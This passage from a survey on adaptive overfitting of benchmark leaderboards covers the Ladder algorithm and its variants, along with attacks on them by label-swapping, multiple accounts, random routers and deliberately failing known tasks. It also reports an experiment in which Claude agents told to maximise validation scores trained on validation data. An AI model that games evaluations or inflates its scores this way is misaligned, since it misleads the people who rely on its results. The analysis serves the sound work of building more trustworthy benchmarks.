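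To see how the Ladder would affect honest competitors, Blum and Hardt used it to re-score 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The competition had 200 teams, with 3,600 test items for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final one. In the top ten, the only changes were that numbers 6 and 8 swapped places in the final ranking and numbers 5, 6 and 7 changed order in the public one. These changes were smaller than the noise. Of the nine submissions behind the public leader, only two differed significantly from it on the private data, after a correction for multiple tests. The re-scoring is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking. It doesn't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting in practice, because Kaggle's own leaderboard had shown little overfitting in this competition.

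### Attacks on the Ladder

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, found that an attacker can exploit the version without parameters because its required margin of improvement shrinks when two submissions are nearly identical. The attacker first submits a list of labels that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero in each later submission. If both labels were wrong before, the score rises by two labels, which is more than the required √2, and the leaderboard confirms the gain. The attacker keeps that swap and tries another. Changing one label at a time would fail because a gain of one label equals the margin without exceeding it.

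Zheng recommends a fixed step size and a simpler rule: show each participant's best score, rounded to a multiple of η. The rounding already creates a margin of half a step. He also worked out what happens when one participant has *M* accounts. Each account can set its own records, so the error grows to the order of

( M log k / n )^(1/3).

A participant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, and the Ladder then gives no protection.

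Hardt found an attack that works with one account. The ordinary boosting attack stalls because random guesses soon stop setting records. An attacker who knows the correct answers to some easy items can avoid this by answering them wrong in the first submissions, then correcting a few more each time, so that every new batch of guesses sets a record and receives a published score. This would be easy with agents, since most can solve some tasks reliably and a scaffold can make an agent fail any task.

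Hardt's *Shaky Ladder* adds noise to both the comparison with the previous best score and the score it publishes. Hardt used differential privacy to prove that the leaderboard error is of order *n*^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors. He also proved that no method can beat an error of order *n*^(−1/3) if its published scores always stay very close to the sample scores, as they do in the original Ladder. Any improvement on *n*^(−0.4) would also improve the best known methods for answering adaptive questions in general, so Hardt expects progress to require new techniques.

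In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n* removed most of the bias from the majority vote. This noise is small on a large test set, but on 500 tasks its standard deviation is 13 percentage points, which would hide nearly every difference between leading agents.

### The one-bit Ladder

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) simplified the Ladder further to limit what AI research agents could learn from a validation set. After each submission, the organiser reveals only whether it beat the best one so far. There is no margin and no published score. The organiser sets the maximum number of submissions, *k*, and the maximum number of improvements in advance, and stops when either is reached.

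This makes the transcripts easy to count. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with. By the time of improvement number *j*, the other *j* − 1 improvements must have occurred somewhere among the remaining *k* − 1 submissions. The number of possible transcripts is therefore

N_j = C(k − 1, j − 1),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *a*. A union bound gives a confidence interval around the sample score of each improved agent, with half-width

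ε_j = √( ln(2N_j / δ_j) / (2n) ).

Here δ_j is the chance of error that the organiser allows for improvement *j*. If the overall chance of error is 5% and there are at most seven improvements, each δ_j can be 0.05/7. All seven intervals then hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. Early improvements have narrower intervals because the developer has learned less by that point.

The organiser must choose the limits before seeing any results. Setting the limit at three after seeing a run with three improvements would produce intervals that are too narrow. The organiser must also keep the scores private until the last submission, since publishing them earlier would give developers more than one bit of information per submission.

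Bertran and colleagues provide narrower intervals for scores far from 50%, because results vary less when an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails. With 5,000 test items and a score of 94%, the interval for the seventh improvement shrinks from 4.7 points on each side to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above.

### The guarantees on 500 tasks

Most of these theorems were written for datasets with thousands of points, but the table applies them to a benchmark of 500 tasks. The theorems for the original Ladder and the Shaky Ladder give only the order of the error, so their rows use an assumed constant factor of one.

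| Method | Submissions | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scores, agents fixed in advance | 1,000 | 10.3 points |
| Plain scores, adaptive agents | 1,000 | None |
| Thresholdout | 1,000 | None |
| Ladder | 1,000 | About 30 points |
| Shaky Ladder | 1,000 | About 30 points |
| Zheng's simplified Ladder, one account | 1,000 | 36 points |
| Zheng's simplified Ladder, ten accounts | 1,000 | About 70 points |
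| One-bit Ladder, up to seven improvements | 50 | 7.5 to 14.9 points |
| One-bit Ladder, up to seven improvements | 1,000 | 7.5 to 20.1 points |

Assuming a constant of one understates the original Ladder's error bound. The explicit inequality in Blum and Hardt's proof gives a bound of about 45 points, even with the best step size. The Shaky Ladder has a better rate, but on 500 tasks its larger logarithmic factors cancel the advantage.

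The one-bit Ladder is the only adaptive method in the table with a margin that might be useful, and that margin is still wide. If the seventh improved agent solves 80% of the tasks, the narrower intervals put its population score between about 67% and 90%. The organiser would need about 27,600 tasks to reduce the widest margin in the 50-submission case to 2 points. With the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, the margins would range from 20 to 40 points.

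These are worst-case figures, and actual errors should be much smaller. In Blum and Hardt's simulation of an attack, the error was about as large as that of the luckiest random guess, which would be about 7 points for 1,000 guesses on 500 tasks. The Ladder should therefore make overfitting to an agent benchmark harder, but its theorem doesn't prove that a lead of two or three points is real.

### Assumptions that agent benchmarks break

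All the margins in the table assume the tasks are independent random draws. Contributed tasks often come in groups, for example when one person writes several tasks about the same software. An agent that solves one task in a group is likely to solve the others. If 500 tasks consisted of 100 groups of five near-copies, they would give about as much precision as 100 independent tasks, and the widest margin in the 50-submission case would grow from 14.9 to 33 points.

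Theorists know less about dependent data. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer, 2022) proves that differential privacy still prevents overfitting in some cases where the data points depend on each other, and gives an example that shows the limit of this result. It also extends the argument based on short transcripts to dependent data. To use these results, an organiser would first have to measure how strongly the tasks depend on each other.

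The methods also require that developers learn about the hidden tasks only through the organiser's answers, so they don't protect a benchmark whose tasks and graders are public. Even when tasks are hidden, run logs, costs and running times can show which ones an agent solved. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the Ladder's protection also weakens when an organiser publishes results on many criteria. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that contamination during training would also bypass their one-bit limit, and suggest collecting new data after the model's training has ended.

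The limit of one account per participant is hard to enforce when a company can submit through subsidiaries, partners or outside users of its model. Even honest teams can weaken the protection by learning from each other. If ten teams each have a Ladder and all copy whatever raised a rival's score on the public leaderboard, every team's next agent depends on ten sets of records. A valid bound must then count all ten sets, as in Zheng's formula for ten accounts.

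Finally, the theorems are usually stated for classifiers that give the same answers every time, while an agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. This problem is less serious than the others. The counting argument still holds if the organiser scores each submission once and treats every rerun as a new submission. But reruns then count towards the limits. If chance decides 100 of the 500 tasks afresh in each run, a developer who submits the same agent 50 times to a one-bit Ladder will see about four "improvements", including the first. The organiser also has to count any rerun requested after a crash or a timeout, since a developer who can ask for another run after a bad result gets an extra chance at a lucky score.

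## Why publishing many scores weakens the protection

The Ladder protects a hidden test set because most submissions set no record, so their developers learn very little. This argument depends on having one ranking. Agent leaderboards often have several, since users care about more than the overall success rate. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues list each agent's cost next to its accuracy, and a separate dashboard covers consistency, robustness and safety. Two agents share the top score of 9.2% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but one is listed as costing $111.11 and the other $1.74.

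Each added measure gives a submission another chance to get a best score and therefore trigger feedback. Allouah and Duchi worked out how much larger the test set has to be as a result.

### Weighted leaderboards and frontier capacity

In their model, an organiser scores every submission on *d* criteria, such as error rates on *d* kinds of task. These scores form the submission's *profile*. Users combine them using a *weighting*, a set of *d* non-negative weights that add up to 1. In each round of a *weighted leaderboard*, a developer enters a new submission and a user chooses a weighting. The organiser replies with an estimate of the lowest weighted error that any submission so far would have on an unlimited supply of tasks. Developers and users may base their choices on all earlier replies, and the organiser succeeds if all *k* replies are accurate to within a chosen error. The original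 Ladder solves this problem for a single fixed weighting.

Allouah and Duchi give an example with two criteria and three error profiles, submitted in this order: (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). With equal weights, the first has a weighted error of 0.5 and the second 0.4, so the second takes the lead by 0.1. With all the weight on the second criterion, the third has an error of 0.1 and leads by 0.3. Each profile is therefore the best so far under some weighting when it arrives. On a leaderboard that always used equal weights, the third would have scored 0.5 and set no record.

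*Frontier capacity* is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each new one beats all the earlier ones by at least a margin γ under some allowed weighting. If b_t is the profile in round *t*, there must be a weighting w_t such that

w_t · b_s − w_t · b_t ≥ γ for every earlier profile b_s.

The capacity limits how often a leaderboard can report a clear improvement. With one ranking and a margin of 10 points, the capacity is 11, because after the first submission the error can fall by 10 points at most ten times. If users can rank agents by any one of five criteria but can't combine them, the capacity is 51. If they can combine criteria freely, it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For one simulation, Allouah and Duchi constructed 4,096 profiles on 36 criteria, with each profile in turn taking the lead by at least 2 points.

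### From log *k* to √*k*

The paper's main result gives the number of hidden tasks needed for a fixed accuracy as the number of submissions, *k*, grows. If the number of criteria stays fixed, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to log *k*, as it would for agents fixed in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log *k*, the test set has to grow in proportion to √*k*. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by about 32. Between these two cases, the number of tasks needed to offset adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

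The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so the number of criteria need not be large. However, the theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it doesn't give the number at which a particular leaderboard becomes unreliable. It also assumes a full-sized sample for every criterion. An organiser who divides 70 tasks into categories has far fewer for each, so luck affects each category score more.

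The √*k* rate restates Steinke and Ullman's limit of about *n*² arbitrary adaptive questions as a number of tasks. The original Ladder avoids that limit by keeping only the best score accurate, but that approach no longer helps when there are enough criteria.

The proof shows how someone could use a weighted leaderboard to get answers to arbitrary questions about the population. The questioner prepares a sequence of separated profiles and their weightings in advance. Suppose the answer to the next question is an unknown average μ between −1 and 1. The questioner submits a model that has the next profile, with a small amount that depends on μ added to its score on every criterion. This amount is too small to make the model lose its lead, so the reported best score belongs to the new model, and the questioner can calculate μ from it.

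In the example with two criteria, the construction multiplies every profile by 0.95 and adds 0.025 × (1 + μ) to each criterion. With equal weights, the second submission has an error of 0.405 + 0.025μ, which is between 0.38 and 0.43. The first submission's error is at least 0.475, so the second submission leads for any value of μ. If the organiser reports 0.410, μ is 0.2. Any error in the reported score produces an error 40 times as large in μ, so the argument works only when the margin between profiles is large compared with the leaderboard's error.

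The √*k* penalty remains even if the organiser publishes only the name of the leading submission. The questioner submits two models with the same starting profile, one carrying the unknown μ and the other a known number such as 0. The winner's name shows whether μ is above or below 0. The next pair uses a fresh profile to compare μ with 0.5 or −0.5, and each further pair halves the remaining range. If the organiser always names the true winner, five pairs narrow the range from 2 to about 0.06. The one-bit Ladder avoids this problem because it has one ranking and limits the number of improvements.

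### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also designed a method whose cost comes close to these limits. Their *Frontier Ladder* keeps a list of profiles and handles each round as follows:

1. Compute the new submission's profile on the hidden tasks.
2. Find the allowed weighting under which it improves most on the profiles in the list.
3. Compare that improvement with a threshold, using added noise.
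4. If it passes, add noise to the whole profile and put it on the list.
5. Answer the user's request with the lowest weighted error in the list.

The second step has to consider every allowed weighting, including those nobody has requested yet. Suppose the list contains the error profile (0, 1), and (1, 0) arrives with a request that puts all the weight on the first criterion. The new profile is worse under that weighting, so a method that checked only that weighting would discard it. A later user who cared only about the second criterion would then see a best error of 1, when the true best is 0.

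Frontier capacity limits how many profiles can join the list, and the number of hidden tasks required grows roughly with the square root of that capacity. If the capacity is larger than the number of submissions, ignoring the list and adding noise to every answer requires fewer hidden tasks, and the requirement then scales with about √*k*.

The method is far from practical. With the settings in the proof, scoring 1,000 submissions on five criteria, with an error of 10 points and a 10% chance of failure, would require about 4.8 billion hidden tasks, even if the unspecified constants take their smallest allowed value. An organiser can reduce the capacity by supporting fewer weightings, but then some users can't compare agents on the tasks that matter to them. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler method could give useful comparisons with a realistic number of tasks.

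### Attacks with random routers

Allouah and Duchi tested the problem on real data by attacking copies of four language-model benchmarks. In their attack, which resembles the earlier one with two agents, a *router* uses a random rule to choose which of two models answers each question. Because both models' scores on every question were already available, Allouah and Duchi could score thousands of routers without running either model.

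The experimenters used a small part of each benchmark to choose the two models, another part as the reused test set, and the rest as held-out data. The attacker submitted the random routers, then built a final router that followed the majority vote of those that had done well. The experimenters compared two kinds of feedback. One revealed a router's overall score only if that score set a record. The other revealed its full profile if the profile was *non-dominated*, meaning that no earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

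Each benchmark had 250 trials, and each trial used a new random split between reused and held-out questions. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. The table shows the 90th percentile of the score gap across trials. The score gap is the leaderboard error, measured using the held-out questions in place of the population. A *false winner* is a final router that ranked first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

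| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Gap, profiles | Gap, records only | False winners, profiles | False winners, records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 points | 7.22 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 points | 2.00 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 points | 3.48 points | 100% | 61.2% |
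| Average | | | 8.36 points | 4.14 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial, so every first place on the reused questions was false.

The amount of feedback explains much of the difference. On HELM Lite, the attacker saw the profiles of about 13,000 random routers in an average trial, but only two random routers set an overall record across all 250 trials. The routers mixed the models ranked third and fourth, so they almost never beat the leader overall, but they often had a combination of ten scores that no earlier submission dominated. On LiveBench, one of the two models ranked first, and with only 204 questions, luck could affect the scores a lot, so feedback on records alone was enough to produce a false winner in most trials.

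The experimenters then revealed results only when a router beat all earlier submissions by a minimum margin, either overall or under some weighting. With a half-point margin on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell from 93.2% to 66.8% with profiles and from 56.0% to 8.4% with overall records. Larger margins reduced false winners further but also hid real improvements. On three of the four benchmarks, a large enough margin made the published best profile-based score less accurate again.

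These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The false-winner rates also depend on the competition, since the final router had to beat 68 genuine models on HELM Capabilities but only seven on the Open LLM Leaderboard. All four benchmarks use questions with single answers and have fixed, archived scores. Agents' results vary between runs, which weakens this kind of attack, and each submission is expensive. The cheapest full run on Terminal-Bench-Science costs $380, and at that price 32,768 submissions would cost about $12.5 million. However, agent benchmarks have fewer tasks, and the LiveBench attack needed far fewer submissions.

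### Per-task results and logs

Category scores are averages, but many organisers also publish the result on each task, which can reveal much more information. The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. It applies the margin for answers of limited length to an agent that a developer builds after seeing one earlier submission's results on 500 hidden tasks.

| Published after one submission | Maximum information | Guaranteed margin for the next agent |
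|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 6.1 points |
| Whether it beat a fixed score | 1 bit | 6.6 points |
| Total score | 9 bits | 10.0 points |
| Scores in five categories of 100 tasks | 33 bits | 16.4 points |
| Result on every task | 500 bits | 59.2 points |

Per-task results also make the attack with two agents much stronger. In the earlier example, the agents differed on 100 of 500 tasks, and 100 random rules gave a false gain of 4.3 points when the attacker saw only total scores. With per-task results, the attacker knows which rules chose the right agent on each disputed task and can give each rule its own voting weight. Finding weights that choose the right agent on every disputed task means solving 100 equations with 100 unknowns. A solution almost always exists, so the false gain rises to the full 10 points.

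Full logs usually contain the text of each task, every command the agent issued, and the output it received. A developer who reads them can recognise the tasks and write fixes for particular failures. Publishing the logs of a hidden test therefore makes many of its tasks effectively public.

The same information is very useful for honest development. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had an AI system repeatedly rewrite the scaffold of a model that classified texts. With access to only the code and scores of earlier versions, the system produced scaffolds with a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding summaries of the logs raised this to 34.9%, while access to the full logs raised it to 50.0%. In the largest setting studied, one evaluation could produce up to 10 million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) of such material. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026)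 also reports that raw records of failures worked better than heavily summarised ones.

At least part of the improvement in *Meta-Harness* was real. The final scaffold scored 48.6% on test data that the system never saw during the search, compared with 40.9% for the best existing design. Logs help a developer find general faults in an agent as well as quirks of particular tasks, so an organiser who withholds them slows both real progress and overfitting.

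### What users and auditors lose

Overall scores can hide differences that matter to users. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied logs from τ-Bench Airline, where agents handle simulated customers' requests. Their scores made Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo look about equally reliable, but simulated customers who pushed for exceptions were about four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break company policy as they were to persuade Gemini 2.5 Flash.

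The logs also helped Kirgis and colleagues find faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Some had ambiguous instructions, and others had reference solutions that contradicted the policy given to the agent. After they removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. That 19.2-point error is larger than any of the average score gaps in the router experiments.

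Other errors come from the software that runs the evaluation. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined airline tasks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard where a general-purpose scaffold was 13 points behind one built for the benchmark. The general scaffold often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so the grader scored only 51% of its runs and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded runs from saved records, the gap closed.

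Liu also found that the leaderboard had counted some model calls twice, an error nobody could have detected from the scores alone. It exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs. The $111.11 listed on SciCode may be one of the inflated costs, since most runs with that scaffold were affected. The organisers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings to the site.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results on individual test items by default. Users could then check whether a model handles cases like theirs, and regulators could check developers' claims. To address the concern that this would increase contamination, the paper suggests holdouts, access for verified users, and delayed release. These measures limit adaptive overfitting only if they also keep the results from developers while the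 test is still in use. For example, Kapoor and colleagues encrypt their logs so that automated scrapers can't collect them for training data, but they give everyone the decryption script. This reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't stop a developer from tuning an agent to the logs.

The conflict is strongest for hidden tests. If the tasks and graders are public, as they are for Terminal-Bench, developers can produce their own logs, and withholding the official ones mainly hurts outsiders who can't afford to run the agents. For hidden tests, Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators restricted access to the logs, so they could look for faults without developers seeing the logs. Informing ordinary users while protecting the test is harder, because developers can also read any public comparison of agents by category, cost or safety.

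## What studies of reused test sets have found

In theory, plain scores can become useless once the number of adaptive submissions approaches the number of test items. Researchers have probably trained more models than that for some popular tests, yet two large studies from 2019 found little harm from reuse. Both studies predate today's agents and examined classifiers, which are programs that sort images or records into categories. Recent work on benchmark reuse still starts from their results.

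The most direct way to look for overfitting is to test systems on new items drawn the same way as the reused ones. The *fresh-sample gap* is a system's score on the reused items minus its score on the new ones.

### New images for old tests

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs, with 10 and 1,000 categories respectively. By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers on them for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set for each, with 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They used the original image sources and labelling instructions, and ran a wide range of published classifiers on the new images.

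Every classifier scored lower, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain drops of this size, since 10,000 images give a 95% margin of error of about 1 point.

That leaves two possible causes. Overfitting to the old images would have inflated the old scores, and harder new images would have lowered the new ones. Nobody can separate these effects by looking at a single classifier, so Recht and colleagues compared older classifiers with newer ones, which were developed after more years of tuning on the old images. If the tuning had mainly produced overfitting, the newer classifiers' lead over the older ones should have shrunk on the new images.

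The classifiers ranked almost the same on the new test images as on the old ones, but the better classifiers led by more. A line fitted to new scores against old scores had a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 on ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19). A classifier that led another by 1 point on the old CIFAR-10 images therefore led by about 1.7 points on the new ones.

Harder images probably caused the drop in scores. The ImageNet team had paid workers to select the photos in a grid that showed a given category. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test from one pool of photos, varying how often workers had selected them. Scores were 11.8 points lower than on the original test when workers had selected the photos 73% of the time on average, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 2.1 points higher at 93%.

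A slope above 1 may look like a sign that newer classifiers are more robust, but a test that is harder for everyone can also produce it. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a classifier with skill *s* has accuracy

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

where μ is the average difficulty of the images and σ is its spread. If only μ rises, every classifier moves down by the same distance on the scale Φ⁻¹(accuracy). The last column of the table shows that distance for some of their results.

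| Test | Classifier | Old images | New images | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (pre-neural method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best in 2019 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (pre-neural method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 0.32 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | Best in 2019 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.36 |

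On CIFAR-10 the shift is nearly the same for the weakest and the best classifier, so there is no sign that overfitting built up over the years. On ImageNet the shift is slightly larger for the best classifier than for the weakest. With a shift of 0.32, the best classifier would have scored 73.6% on the new images, 1.4 points more than it did. Overfitting might explain the difference, but so might sampling error or a wider spread of difficulty in the new set.

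These comparisons can't detect overfitting that lowers every classifier's new score by the same amount. Recht and colleagues note that testing for this would probably require new images from the same random draw as the old ones, rather than from a second round of collection.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle usually decides at random which of a competition's test items count towards the public score and which towards the private one. A submission's public score minus its private score therefore estimates how far it overfitted the public items. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

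The most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the largest of which had 35,247 submissions. In 29 of them, the average gap across all submissions was between about −2 and +2 points, and it was positive about as often as negative, as expected by chance. Results looked similar in the other 86 competitions, which used different measures.

Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of submissions. The leaders' public scores were about 1 point too high in a competition on predicting insurance purchases and about 1 point too low in one on speech recognition. Roelofs and colleagues estimated that any overfitting among top submissions typically affected accuracy by less than 1 point.

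A stricter test did find irregularities. It measured, for each submission, how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. In the four largest accuracy competitions, improbably large gaps were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among first submissions, when teams had had the least chance to adapt. Overfitting would produce this pattern. But on a test with hundreds of thousands of items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and many submissions probably came from the same standard software, so their errors were related.

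Five competitions scored by accuracy had much larger gaps. One had a non-random split. Another had about 4,000 test items, all from recordings of just seven people. Of the other three, one had only 90 public test items, and the other two had only 209 and 100 private ones. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as adaptive overfitting, because the gap became smaller among the very best submissions. They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

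Rankings often change substantially when a competition ends. This can happen without overfitting, because chance easily reorders teams whose scores are nearly equal.

### Large tests and similar models

The size of the test sets explains part of these results. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on the 50,000 images that ImageNet researchers used for testing is 0.19 points, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good classifiers would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy by chance. With 500 tasks, the difference would be about 6 points. An adaptive attack could still inflate scores much more, so the mild overfitting also depends on how researchers behave and what they build.

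Researchers tend to build similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compares 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. At the classifiers' average accuracy of 75.6%, this agreement implies a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, which would reduce how much luck inflates the top score by about a third.

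Similarity also strengthens the guarantee for classifiers fixed in advance. With 50,000 images, the standard union bound keeps 257,397 classifiers within 1 point of their population scores. A bound that uses the 85% agreement covers about four times as many. But the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers, so for a fixed number it shrinks by only about 4%. If some images are easy for every classifier and errors on the rest are independent, the test set could support about 100 million classifiers.

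The researchers found the same pattern when software searched for good designs on CIFAR-10. Twenty designs picked at random from the search agreed on 97.5% of the images. At their accuracy of 96.8%, two designs with independent errors would agree on 93.8%, so the correlation between their errors is again about 0.6.

This explanation probably also applies to agents, since many of them share a model. It may be one reason Xu and colleagues estimated less inflation on SWE-bench Verified than equally skilled agents with independent errors would produce, though differences in skill also contributed.

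### Many possible answers and limited memory

ImageNet's large number of possible answers may have protected it from overfitting, as having many answers limited the attacks by Feldman and colleagues. But this can't be the main reason for the Kaggle results, because forty of those competitions used AUC, a measure mostly used for yes-or-no predictions, and they also showed little overfitting.

Coding tasks have even more possible answers, but the attack with two agents showed that this no longer helps against overfitting once a developer has two working versions to choose between.

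Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, looked at the analyst instead. They treat an analyst's knowledge as a state that each new answer updates. In one version the analyst gradually forgets, so that the effect of old answers shrinks by a factor λ at every step. The guaranteed error after *t* questions is then of order

√( K ln t / n ), with K = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ),

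leaving out smaller factors, compared with √(*t*/*n*) for an analyst who remembers everything. *K* is roughly the number of recent answers that matter. It is 1 when λ is 0.5, 22 when λ is 0.9 and 458 when λ is 0.99. In the other version the analyst anchors on early results and lets each new answer count for less than the one before. This also gives an error that grows only slowly with the number of questions, provided the organiser adds noise to the answers.

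Arora and Zhang (2021) object in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that nobody can really test the assumption that a research community forgets. This assumption looks weak for agent development, where software can store every earlier version, score and log. The system in *Meta-Harness* worked best when it could read all of them.

### Clear improvements and short descriptions

Another possible explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. Recht and colleagues considered this plausible but found little evidence for or against it. Agent developers don't obviously behave this way, since at least half of the 2025 records on SWE-bench Verified were gains of four tasks or fewer. Developers also follow several measures at once, which Allouah and Duchi showed weakens the algorithm's protection.

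Arora and Zhang argue that overfitting depends less on how many models researchers tried than on how long the instructions for rebuilding the best one must be. They imagine a referee who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created, and so knows everything people knew up to then and nothing later. If this referee can rebuild a model from the training data and a short description, the earlier argument about short answers implies a limit on how much the model can have overfitted.

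The referee must not know about techniques newer than ImageNet. The instructions can specify momentum, an older training technique, in a few words, but they have to explain batch normalisation in full. Batch normalisation is newer, and it may have become popular because it raised scores on tests like ImageNet.

Arora and Zhang wrote such instructions for ResNet-152, which had a 4.49% error rate on ImageNet with five guesses allowed per image. The instructions took between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they measured English text and whether the referee already knew AlexNet, an influential earlier classifier. With 95% confidence, the true error rate was at most 7.39% for the shortest version and 9.49% for the longest. Overfitting could therefore account for no more than 3 to 5 percentage points, however many models researchers had tried.

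This guarantee needs a large test. For a 426-bit description and 500 tasks, the earlier formula for short answers gives a margin of 55 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 60,000 tasks.

### An experiment with AI agents as analysts

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea about short descriptions in 2026, using copies of Claude Opus running in Claude Code as the analysts. Unlike people, who can't unlearn what they know about a test, an AI agent can start again with only a prompt and a few files. The eight datasets covered census records, synthetic gene data, text sentiment, image classification (two datasets), image generation, text prediction and people's preferences between chatbot answers.

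The agents had three roles:

1. An *explorer* repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and saw its score on a validation set, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. A *compressor* read the explorer's records and described the strategy behind each new best model in at most 64 or 32 tokens.
3. A *reproducer* received only this description, the training data and some starter code, and built a model without access to the validation set.

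The explorers produced 41 best-so-far models, or checkpoints. With descriptions of either 32 or 64 tokens, the reproducers matched 38 of them, meaning their validation results were at most 5% worse in relative terms. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Reproducers that received no description did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions did contain the useful information. One strategy for text prediction still worked when the compressor cut its description to 16 tokens, but performance fell sharply at 8.

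Another set of explorers received feedback only through the one-bit Ladder. On all eight datasets, they did at least as well on a separate holdout as explorers that saw exact scores. On the five classification datasets, validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points, and every difference was within the guaranteed interval.

The explorers with exact scores didn't visibly overfit either, although they kept written notes on every round, so forgetting can't be the reason in their case. The validation sets may have been large enough to limit overfitting. The smallest classification set had 5,000 images, and at 94% accuracy the luckiest of 300 equally good models would gain only about 1 point by chance. The test for successful reproduction would not detect an error that small, because its 5% tolerance is 4.7 points at 94% accuracy.

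Claude is also an imperfect stand-in for the sleeping referee, because it has probably learned from years of papers about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A short description can therefore name a technique that became popular because it worked well on the images in those datasets. The holdout would not reveal any resulting overfitting, since Bertran and colleagues made it by randomly splitting the standard test images. The synthetic gene data avoids this problem, and the reproducers matched all four checkpoints on it.

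Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause overfitting. They let explorers open the validation data and told them their only goal was to maximise the validation score. For some datasets they also made the task easier to exploit, for example by cutting the CIFAR-10 validation set to 200 images and giving 10% of the images wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to match any of these 38. Their failures at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints were false alarms.

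The explorers got these inflated scores by training on the validation data. This is contamination rather than adaptive overfitting, because the gains came from the answers and not from repeated scores. The experiment shows that failure to reproduce is a good sign of large, crude cheating. It is still unknown whether it can also detect a gain of two or three points from honest tuning.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

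*The Leaderboard Illusion* provides the main evidence that competition can distort a leaderboard. It analysed two million votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few providers could test several unpublished variants at once and choose which scores to publish. Meta tested the most, with 27 variants.

Luck alone would give such a provider an advantage. If 27 equally good variants each received 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the luckiest would win about 52% of its votes, which is worth about 16 points on Arena's rating scale.

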